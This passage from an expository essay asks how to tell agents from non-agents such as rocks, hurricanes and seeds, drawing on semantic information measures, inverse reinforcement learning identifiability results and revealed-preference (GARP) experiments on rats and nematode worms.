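Wentworth's own suggestion, in *Distributed Decisions*, is that resources are the few totals, such as dollars and items, through which distant decisions mainly affect one another. A cashier in upstate New York needs to know almost nothing about station 13 on her company's assembly line in Shenzhen. But if the station spends ten cents more on each item, the shop has to charge about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops have 10,000 fewer to sell. Such totals contain almost everything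 about the factory that matters to the shop. A program could in principle look for them in the physics of the simulated world.

Wentworth notes an exception: the shop's concrete walls carry information about the factory's concrete walls, but they aren't a resource, because nobody's decisions control this information. A commenter added that we usually think of resources as things that get used up, while Wentworth's totals are supposed to persist over long distances. Wentworth agreed that further conditions were needed, involving control or ownership and adding up, but said he didn't yet have a precise idea of them.

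The conditions would have to exclude a lot. Two touching blocks of metal affect each other mainly through the heat that passes between them, and amounts of heat add up too. If we looked only at the totals, heat would count as a resource for the blocks, even though neither block decides anything.

### Seeds, ascetics and hurricanes

Even on Earth, where we can recognise most resources, some agents ignore them. An ascetic turns down money and most food. A machine whose only goal is to keep a lamp lit has no reason to collect batteries while the lamp is plugged in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model allows for this, because a resource has value only if the agent's best plan includes an action that requires it. A dry seed, if we count plants as agents, may take in nothing for years.

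Some things that aren't agents also gather resources. A fire takes in fuel and oxygen, a hurricane draws energy from warm water, and a sugar crystal in syrup grows by taking up sugar.

Changing the situation helps with some of these cases. If someone unplugs the lamp, the machine should start looking for batteries. If someone waters the seed, it may sprout, but taking in water isn't enough evidence because dead seeds swell in water too. Fires also respond to changes by growing when they reach more wood. We need a way to distinguish systems that use information about their surroundings from systems that only take in fuel or water from them.

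In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a test based on how much of the information a system has about its surroundings helps it continue to exist. Information here means statistical correlation, so a footprint carries information about a shoe. They call the part that affects the system's existence "semantic information".

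To measure it, they first need a score for how well something continues to exist, which they call its viability. They use the negative of its entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the period. Entropy is high when a system could be in any of a huge number of states, as a rock could after crumbling into dust, and low when it stays within a few. A higher V therefore means that the system has kept its order.

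They then scramble the correlations between systems and surroundings. The value of the information is

V (as things are) − V (after scrambling).

If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would turn to dust within a year as if we had left them alone, so the information a rock carries about its field is worth very little. If we moved hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, always to places with warm water and cool air, after an hour they would be in much the same condition as hurricanes we hadn't moved. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter remembers where the food is. If we moved the bird to another forest, those memories would be useless, and it would be more likely to die within the year.

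Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate an example in which food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle place and knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food that is in the same place as itself or in the next one, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the useful information is

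−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival. If the agent goes too long without food, it enters a disordered "death" state that it almost never leaves. After five steps, scrambling all the information lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit scrambled.

The same reasoning applies to some of the other cases. Many seeds sprout only after a long period of cold, so a seed that has been through one carries information about the season. If we moved it to a place where winter was about to begin, it might sprout just before the frost.

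| System | Period | Takes in resources? | Effect of scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | A year | No | Almost none |
| Hurricane | An hour | Yes | Almost none |
| Sugar crystal moved between jars of the same syrup | A day | Yes | Almost none |
| Bird that hides food | A year | Yes | More likely to die |
| Seed waiting for spring | An hour | No | Almost none |
| Seed waiting for spring | A year | Only after it sprouts | More likely to die |

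An ascetic who used his knowledge of where food was only to avoid it would survive longer if we scrambled that knowledge. His information would have negative value, as it does for a bacterium that detects food and swims away. Kolchinsky and Wolpert still count such information, because their measure of the amount of information includes every bit that changes viability, for better or worse.

### How far the measure can separate the cases

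The hurricane scores low partly because Kolchinsky and Wolpert move it only to other warm seas. It wouldn't last long over a desert. Fires are an even harder case, because a fire burns where the wood is. If scrambling put some fires in the middle of lakes, they would go out, and by this measure fires would have information about where wood is.

Even a rock can score above zero on a test for useful information. Suppose half our rocks are granite and lie in pools of acid, while the other half are limestone and lie in dry fields. If we shuffled the rocks between the two places, some of the limestone would end up in acid and dissolve. Before the shuffle, the rocks therefore have one bit of useful information, because we can tell where a rock lies from its type, and this match keeps the limestone intact.

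Kolchinsky and Wolpert also measure the information that a system picks up over time, as a bacterium does when it senses which way the food is. The rocks would score 0 on this version, because neither the acid nor the dry field changes them in a way that helps them last. This version is therefore the better test for a rock. A fire might still score above 0, because it spreads to wherever there is wood within reach. But a fire that reaches a wide river usually stops, even if there is a forest on the other side, much as James's iron filings stop at the card.

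The viability score is also hard to choose. Entropy doesn't distinguish between an animal that survives and one that somehow turns into a different, equally orderly animal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a human and a rhinoceros, which both have low entropy. One could instead use the probability that the system stays within a set of living states, but it is extremely hard to say which states those are, even for a bacterium.

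They admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, just as an economist might choose a utility function for somebody else. But they answer that viability has a meaning for every physical system, and that almost any goal requires its owner to go on existing. This is a good reason to expect high scores from most agents, but some goals don't require survival for long. A machine whose goal was to light a lamp once and then fall apart could be very good at finding electricity, but its information would do little for its survival.

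The measure suggests a way around the circularity in Wentworth's problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an agent. A program could therefore look for agents without a list of resources, by searching a simulated world for the boundaries and periods of time that give the highest scores. It could then identify what the useful information in a system was about. In the example with five places, the information is about the position of the food, so the program would have found a resource as well as an agent.

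They leave this search to future work. They also suggest searching for the starting conditions that give the highest score. This seems risky, because an unrestricted search would find arrangements like the granite in acid and the limestone in dry fields. It would be better to limit the program's search to conditions that occur in its world.

### What "nearby" has to mean

Udell looks at how a system handles nearby resources, and a simulated forager shows why "nearby" can't just mean a short distance. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure to an agent that burns fuel as it moves across a flat surface at constant speed. The agent can detect food within one radius and collect it within a smaller one. It turns towards food when it detects it and otherwise goes straight.

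Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the sensor, so that the forager set off in slightly wrong directions, and recorded how long it survived. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The noise made little or no difference up to a certain level, beyond which the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply.

Geometry shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the forager can detect food 10 metres away and collect it from 1 metre away. It will pass close enough to collect the food if it sets off within about 5.7 degrees of the right direction, a range about 11.5 degrees wide. Narrowing the direction down from a full circle to this range takes log₂(360/11.5) ≈ 5 bits. With less information the forager sometimes misses the food, and more information doesn't help it.

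If this forager ignores food 20 metres away, we learn nothing about its goals, because it can't detect the food. If it ignores food 5 metres away, either its sensor is faulty or it doesn't want the food. A resource counts as nearby if the system can detect it through its inputs and get or use it through its outputs.

Seeds in a packet can't reach a glass of water on the same shelf, so the water is not nearby for them. A dog can see a hundred-dollar bill and pick it up, but it can't turn the bill into food. If someone taught the dog to exchange bills for sausages, the bill would become nearby for it, even though the distance between them hadn't changed.

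*Consequentialists* credits Pope with the idea that powerful language models behave coherently towards the patterns that mattered in their training, which may not be the ones we usually associate with agents. A model that only reads and writes text can't respond to a bill lying on the computer. But much of its training rewards it for giving a high probability to the word that comes next. The logarithms of these probabilities add up from word to word, and higher is better, so they have both of the properties that make money a measuring stick. An observer who used them might find very consistent behaviour that an observer using money would miss. Log probabilities are useful for hardly any other goal, though, so they aren't a resource in Udell's sense. The model could use money if someone connected it to a bank account.

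We can still test a rock under this meaning of "nearby", because we know what reaches it. Sunlight warms it, rain wets it, and other objects push it. We can vary each of these and see that the rock never does anything to get more or less of them.

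## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour

A rock never does anything to get more sunlight or less rain, but we still need a way to infer goals from behaviour. AI researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns behaviour that earns rewards someone has specified, while the inverse method works back from observed behaviour to the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed using it to teach machines skills by example and to find out which reward function a natural system optimises. A rock is also a natural system, so we can ask what the method finds when applied to one.

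### From a policy to its rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of several states and the system takes one of its available actions. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state, and nothing earlier makes any difference. A reward function R gives a number to each state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The utility of a history is the sum

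R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility from any starting state. The inverse problem is to find every R for which a known policy is optimal, given everything else about the process.

Ng and Russell found an exact condition. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the system follows its policy, and Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action and in every state,

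(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The vector (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the expected utility of starting there and following the policy. So the condition is that the system could never do better by taking a different action for one step and then returning to its policy.

Suppose a lizard lives in a tank with a sunny spot and a shady spot, and at each step it can stay or switch. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the lizard always heads for the sun, the sunny spot has value 10R(sun) and the shady spot has value R(shade) + 9R(sun). From either spot, the policy leads to the sun and the alternative leads to the shade. The policy is therefore optimal if 10R(sun) ≥ R(shade) + 9R(sun), which simplifies to R(sun) ≥ R(shade). The same calculation for all four policies gives the following results.

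| What the lizard does | Rewards for which this is optimal |
|---|---|
| Heads for the sun | R(sun) ≥ R(shade) |
| Heads for the shade | R(shade) ≥ R(sun) |
| Always stays where it is | R(sun) = R(shade) |
| Always switches | R(sun) = R(shade) |

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for every policy, because it makes the left side 0. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. It is the constant utility function again, and any other constant reward also satisfies the condition.

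Unlike the lizard, a rock has only one action. Its policy therefore has no alternatives to be compared with, and every reward function satisfies the condition. The rock's behaviour is consistent with a reward for being in the sun, being in the shade or splitting in half.

We could give the rock a second action, "trying to move", that leaves it in place. The two actions then have the same effects, so P − Pₐ is zero and every reward still fits. Komanduru and Honorio exclude such cases by assumption, because the policies don't really differ. If we instead pretend that the rock could move between sun and shade, it is like the lizard that always stays, and has to be indifferent between the two.

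When many rewards fit, Ng and Russell pick one by preferring rewards under which the policy beats the next-best action by a wide margin, with a penalty λ for large rewards. For the lizard that heads for the sun, this means maximising

2(R(sun) − R(shade)) − λ(|R(sun)| + |R(shade)|).

Suppose a lizard always seeks the sun and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If the penalty weight λ is less than 2, the inferred reward is 1 for sun and −1 for shade. If λ is more than 2, it is 0 for both. A rock has no margins to add up, so only the penalty matters and the inferred reward is always 0. That seems right for a rock, but the lizard gets the same result under a heavy penalty, so a reward of zero can come from the observer's choice of λ as well as from a lack of goals.

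### A planner as well as a reward

So far we have assumed that the system acts optimally. But someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and contains all of the system's skill and biases.

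Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Without limits on the planner, we can't infer anything about what someone wants, even from complete knowledge of their behaviour. They compare this with Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

They then describe three degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct from any policy. The last column applies them to a rock.

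| Planner | Reward | The rock on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | Follows the rule "stay put until pushed" and wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Hates lying still, and always does what it hates most |

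A rock's behaviour can be described as that of a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest reward. The reward here is Shah's utility function for an arbitrary policy, which rewards whatever the rock does. The same behaviour also fits an anti-greedy planner that has the opposite reward function and always takes the action with the lowest reward. It is absurd to describe a rock as always acting against its own goals, but this description also predicts its behaviour perfectly.

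Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to prefer simple pairs, as scientists prefer simple theories. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 20 bits. Any pair that produces the policy must then be at least 999,980 bits long, because adding the instruction to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of under a million bits. If turning the policy into one of the degenerate pairs takes 30 bits, that pair needs at most 1,000,030 bits, which is within 50 bits of the simplest possible pair.

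A difference of 50 bits is a tiny fraction of a million bits, but when we used it to compare probabilities, it made the rock about 10¹⁵ times as likely to be a device as an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann treat differences of this size as negligible, partly because such differences depend on the programming language.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p produces a policy from a reward R, we can define a planner −p that does what p would do for the opposite reward, and −p produces the same policy from −R. A rat that wants food and is good at finding it therefore behaves exactly like a rat that hates food and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. The second description has two extra minus signs, but the first would have the extra signs in a language whose basic instruction was "avoid" instead of "seek".

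Other ways of measuring simplicity don't solve the problem. Penalising only complicated rewards selects the pair with a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners selects the greedy planner. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the zero-reward pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, but using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could meet that requirement.

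Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias and change their minds when someone argues with them, and a complete pair would have to settle every such question.

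This part of the argument is much weaker than the proof about degenerate pairs. The reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour, because that behaviour is also complicated. A similar argument would apply to physics, where we could describe the history of the universe as starting from empty space and following a single law that lists every later event. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The problem of opposite goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

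The result is less damaging if we only want to know whether something is an agent. In the earlier example, a planner and a goal predicted the rat's turns in twenty mazes with 80 bits, while a list took 200. A degenerate pair can put the whole 80-bit program into the "planner" and set the reward to zero, but the program still searches for food and is still much shorter than the list. We can therefore use simplicity to show that a program which searches for food describes the rat better than a list does, even though we can't use it to decide which part of the program to call the goal.

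Armstrong and Mindermann call the pair with zero reward degenerate because it leaves out a person's preferences. But a rock has no preferences, so it is correct to describe it as following a fixed rule and wanting nothing, which is just a device description.

### What an observer has to assume

People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and an observer has to start with some of them to recover a person's goals.

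One possible assumption is that we can read a system's goals from its inner workings. The same action can fit different goals, as an example from poker shows. Alice is playing against Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the four tens.

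If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Reading the code would tell us Alice's goal only if its parts mean what their names suggest, and for a human brain we would first have to work out what the parts are. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her play would again involve assumptions about people.

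How much these assumptions matter depends on why we want to know the goal. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to predict behaviour, whereas someone might attribute preferences to satisfy them. We can predict what the rat will do without knowing whether it loves food or hates it and is hopeless at avoiding it, but somebody looking after the rat needs to know which is true.

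### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Even if we know the planner, many rewards lead to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards cannot be distinguished using each of several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the present state, the action and the next state.

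The most important case is potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. This never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose the sunny spot has a potential of 10, the shady spot has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9 as before.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stays in the sun | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
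| Goes from sun to shade | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Goes from shade to sun | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stays in the shade | 0 |

A lizard that starts in the sun loses 10 in total whatever it does. It can leave at once and lose 10, or stay for ever and lose 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which also comes to 10. A lizard that starts in the shade gains nothing in total, because its later losses exactly cancel the 9 points it gets for entering the sun.

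Adding these numbers to a reward of zero leaves every policy equally good for the lizard, even though the new reward seems to describe a lizard that loves arriving in the sun and hates leaving it. A constant utility function can therefore look like a strong desire, and an observer who applied the method to a rock could recover such a reward.

When an action has several possible results, behaviour also reveals only the average reward. If jumping lands the lizard in the sun half the time and in the shade otherwise, rewards of 4 for sun and 0 for shade lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 2 for each. Rewards for steps that can't happen may have any value.

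An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A lizard that always heads for the sun shows only that R(sun) is at least as high as R(shade). Suppose instead that it goes to the sun, or stays there, 80% of the time. A common model, like the one behind MacDermott and colleagues' score, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × A), where A is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best action. The odds of 4 to 1 then give

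β × 0.9 × (R(sun) − R(shade)) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Skalse and colleagues show that, under this model, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and the averaging over results, provided we know β. The same behaviour implies a difference in reward of 1.54 if β is 1, but only 0.77 if β is 2.

Skalse and colleagues assume that a perfect agent with several best actions takes each of them at least sometimes. The lizard that always heads for the sun therefore can't be indifferent, since an indifferent lizard would sometimes choose the shade. Unfortunately, if we credit a rock with two actions, staying and rolling, the same reasoning implies that it prefers staying, because it never rolls. Under this assumption, every regularity counts as a preference, even one due to weight and friction.

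Skalse and colleagues find that an expert's comparisons can reveal more about its reward than watching it act. If the expert compares every possible pair of short histories, and makes mistakes in a known pattern, an observer can work out the reward for every step that can happen. This method is useful for people, who can answer questions, but not for lizards or rocks.

Recent work has extended these results, but the ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards can vary freely wherever the system never goes.

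Other papers choose one of the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by least squares, which at least makes clear what the calculation estimates. Such a choice lets people compare results but adds nothing to what they know about the system.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that in games with several players, it can be impossible to recover the exact reward from observing one fixed pair of policies. The paper therefore tries to recover a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic responses, and finds that observing one fixed pair can be insufficient for this too.

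### Watching in several environments

An observer can learn more by watching the same system in different surroundings. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about a system's rewards. One comes from how we write rewards down, including the choice of a zero point and unit, and they regard it as superficial. The other comes from having seen too little, and they show that an observer who can choose the environments can remove it.

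Suppose the lizard's reward is 1 in the sun and 0 in the shade, and we want to know its reward in a burrow, which is between 0 and 1. We build a tank with two doors. One leads permanently to the burrow, and the other leads permanently to either the sun or the shade, each with probability 1/2. If the lizard chooses the burrow, its reward there is at least 1/2, and in the next tank we can raise the probability of sun to 3/4. Each tank halves the remaining range, so seven tanks narrow it to a width of 1/128.

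Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. With a precision of 0.01, a million states require only 1.6 times as many environments as a thousand states.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that balance reward against keeping their actions varied. They show that observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can be enough to recover that reward up to a constant.

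The added rewards in the table, which disguise indifference, show why a second discount factor helps. They cancel out when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, a lizard in the sun loses 2 by staying for ever (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) but 10 by leaving at once and staying away. This gives it a reason to stay that a truly indifferent lizard would not have.

Without such variety, a reward that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment can be useless in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough actions have different effects in the new environment, the old data may put essentially no limits on the relevant rewards there. For example, the lizard's behaviour in a tank where nothing can fly is consistent with any value for a flying reward. This result assumes that rewards can vary with the next state.

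All these results assume that the agent chooses well everywhere, or makes mistakes in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that adding environments doesn't solve their own problem, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them. Adding environments doesn't help with a rock either, for a simpler reason. A rock has only one action available in every tank, so observing it in seven tanks rules out no more goals than observing it in one.

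A wind-up toy always goes through the left door. In one tank the left door leads to the sun and the right door to the shade, and in another the left door leads to the shade and the right door to the sun. If rewards may depend only on sun and shade, the toy's behaviour requires R(sun) ≥ R(shade) in the first tank and R(shade) ≥ R(sun) in the second, so the toy can only be indifferent. We have tested the toy for a preference and found none, whereas the rock's behaviour would have fitted any preference.

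### How a method could answer "none"

Asking which goal a system has makes sense only if the system is an agent, and the standard methods assume that it is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, defines the problem as recovering the reward of an agent that acts optimally for some reward. An observer who starts from this assumption can find out that the reward is hard to identify, but not that the assumption is wrong.

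*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward, under the usual model in which agents also value variety. With β set to 1, we can give even random behaviour a utility function after the fact by making the reward for each action the logarithm of its probability. The paper adds that if the system doesn't work as the model assumes, the calculated reward is still well defined but needn't be the system's own.

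Suppose the wind blows a dead leaf around a yard with a sunny patch on the left and a shady patch on the right. At each step, the leaf has an 80% chance of ending up on the left. If we describe it as choosing between staying and switching, the calculation we used for the lizard gives a difference in reward of 1.54, which is the same preference for sun that we found for the lizard.

We can tell the lizard and the leaf apart by moving the screen that casts the shade so that the right side is sunny. The lizard now goes to the right 80% of the time, while the leaf still ends up on the left 80% of the time. If the same reward has to explain both periods, the best one for the leaf is equal in sun and shade, because the leaf was in the sun 80% of the time before the change and 20% after it. The table shows the average number of bits needed to record each move using the best version of each description.

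| System | Period | One reward for sun and shade | Rule with a fixed chance of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Before the change | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Leaf | Before the change | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lizard | Both periods | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Leaf | Both periods | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Modelling the moves as coin tosses would also take 1 bit per move, so over both periods we learn nothing about the leaf from the reward. The example works because we supplied several things the method usually lacks.

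We fixed the list of outcomes in advance. If we had allowed a reward for "being on the left before the change" and another for "being on the left after it", some reward would have fitted the leaf's behaviour in both periods.

We also limited the planner by assuming that both systems would choose higher rewards more often than lower ones, with the same reliability throughout. Otherwise we could have said that the leaf always preferred sunlight but became much worse at finding it when we moved the screen. McGregor and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually also assumes that the environment is known. If we also had to infer the leaf's beliefs, we could say that it was unaware the screen had moved.

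We also compared the reward with a description that has no goal, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices. The last column of the table shows that this description predicted the leaf better than the reward did. Without it, we would know only that the reward predicted the leaf badly. The comparison also has to include better rules than this one. A rule that sends the lizard towards the light 80% of the time would predict its movements as well as a reward does, just as following a smell could explain the rat's turns.

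Komanduru and Honorio's method comes close to being able to show that a system has no goal. It requires the observed policy to be strictly better than every alternative, which excludes the reward of zero. For a lizard that always stays where it is, the sun would have to be better than the shade and the shade better than the sun, so the method finds no solution. They treat this as outside the method's scope, but someone looking for agents could take it as a finding that the lizard has no goal, at least concerning the outcomes on the list.

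Even this method doesn't work for a rock with one action, because the rock's policy has no alternatives to outperform. A method would be more useful if it reported the full set of rewards that fit the behaviour, as Skalse and colleagues do, instead of picking one. That set would contain only constant rewards for the wind-up toy, but every possible reward for the rock. If every reward predicts the rock's behaviour equally well, none of them improves the prediction, so an observer who also considers descriptions without a reward can reasonably say that the rock has no goal.

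## What tests of consistent choice found in rats, worms and slime moulds

Revealed preference testing, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, can show that no reasonable utility function fits a subject's behaviour. Researchers let the subject spend a limited budget at changing prices and check whether its purchases conflict with one another. They don't need a list of what the subject likes, so they have used the method on animals as well as people.

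### Two purchases that conflict

Suppose a subject buys apples and bananas on two days with different prices.

| Price of an apple | Price of a banana | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 2 apples | $4 | $2 |
| $1 | $2 | 2 bananas | $4 | $2 |

On the first day, the subject spent its $4 on two apples when it could have bought four bananas, so two apples must be at least as good as four bananas. If more fruit is better, two apples are therefore better than two bananas. On the second day, it chose two bananas when it could have had four apples, so by the same reasoning two bananas are better than two apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can satisfy both conditions. The subject also wasted money, which Wentworth would use as the measuring stick. It could have bought the same fruit for $4 instead of $8 by buying the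 bananas on the first day and the apples on the second.

Now suppose the subject buys one apple and two bananas on the first day, and two apples and one banana on the second. Each day, the bundle it buys costs $4 and the other costs $5, which is more than it can afford, so its purchases don't conflict. They maximise, for example, the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas.

The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let pⁱ·x be the cost of bundle x at the prices of purchase i. As *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) defines it, bundle xⁱ is directly revealed preferred to xʲ if the subject bought xⁱ when xʲ cost no more:

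pⁱ·xʲ ≤ pⁱ·xⁱ.

GARP requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from xⁱ to xʲ, then xⁱ cost at least as much as xʲ when the subject bought xʲ. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

To find such a function, one looks for a utility Uᵢ for each purchase, and a positive number λᵢ for the value of an extra dollar at that purchase, such that

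Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pⁱ·xʲ − pⁱ·xⁱ)

for every pair of purchases. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) calls these the Afriat inequalities. For the conflicting purchases they give U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive. For the consistent purchases, U₁ = U₂ = 2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 will do.

### Why more has to be better

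The theorem can test a subject's choices only if we assume that the subject wants more of something. Chambers and Echenique (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, point out that if utility functions could have any shape, a constant one would fit all possible data. The subject who wasted $4 might be indifferent to fruit. A utility function written after the fact would also fit the subject's choices if it assigned 1 to two apples, 1 to two bananas and 0 to every other bundle. These are the same two kinds of utility function that fit a rock, and economists have to exclude both before they can test whether choices are consistent.

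They can do so with a weak assumption called local non-satiation, which says that whatever bundle the subject has, some slightly different bundle would be better. A constant utility function violates this everywhere, and the after-the-fact function violates it at the bundles the subject bought, because nothing is better than those. *New developments in revealed preference theory* explains that any record of purchases that fits a locally non-satiated function also fits one that always rises and in which extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate, so assuming these much stronger properties excludes no further data.

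Kagel and Battalio, two economists who tested demand theory on animals, complained that many "pure" economic theories were stated in a way that made them almost impossible to falsify. Demand theory avoids this problem only if the experimenter fixes the list of goods in advance and has some reason to think the animal wants more of them.

### Rats on a budget

In experiments with animals, the price of a good can be the effort needed to get it. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) reports two series of experiments that varied the prices of goods and the size of the budget. The animals took more of a good when its price fell and less when it rose. Very large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour, so the orderly results hold only within a range of prices.

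When the price of a good rises, the animal can afford less, and even something with no preferences would then buy less. Buying less of the good therefore isn't enough to show consistent choice. Experimenters can correct for this by raising the animal's budget until it can just afford what it bought before.

Suppose a rat has 100 lever presses a day to spend on food pellets and sips of a drink, at one press each, and takes 60 pellets and 40 sips. The experimenter then requires two presses per pellet and raises the budget to 160 presses, exactly enough for the original bundle. If the rat now takes 70 pellets and 20 sips, it violates GARP. It first chose 60 pellets and 40 sips when it could have had 70 and 20 for only 90 presses, but then chose 70 and 20 when it could still have had 60 and 40. Taking any number of pellets above 60 after the change would create the same conflict.

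*Demand curves for animal consumers* reports that the animals' demand fell as prices rose, with and without this correction. It also reports that essential goods were complements, meaning that a higher price for one reduced consumption of the other too. Inessential goods were either independent or substitutes, and the animals switched to the cheaper of two substitutes. An observer could use these patterns to predict what a rat will do at new prices, so a utility function that captures them is not trivial.

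Consistent choices don't show that a rat calculates utilities. *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, which reports two series of experiments on rats choosing between two goods, describes demand theory as less a psychological theory than a definition of utility.

### Worms between two streams of food

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied GARP to an animal with only 302 neurons. They used two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes the worms grow faster. A vacuum clamp held a hungry worm by its middle at the border between two streams, each carrying one of the foods, and left its head free to swing between them. Electrodes recorded every pumping contraction of the worm's throat.

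The pumps served as money, because a pump used in one stream could not be used in the other. Doubling the density of the bacteria in a stream halved their price in pumps, since the worm needed half as many to swallow the same amount. Each worm fed for only 12 minutes so that it would not become full.

The experiment used seven combinations of densities and 203 worms, with 6 to 28 in each group. About half had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and these trained worms preferred the better food more strongly than the others did. All the groups made a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was denser relative to the other food. When it was dilute enough, even worms that preferred it made most of their pumps on the other food.

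The average choices contained no violations of GARP, either among the trained worms or among the untrained ones. They also closely fitted a utility function that economists often use for people:

U = (βhᵠ + (1 − β)mᵠ)^(1/φ).

Here h and m are the amounts of the better and the worse food, β is the weight on the better food, and φ reflects how easily one food replaces the other, with φ = 1 for perfect substitutes. Training raised both β and φ. These two numbers summarise each group's seven average choices and can be used to predict choices at other prices.

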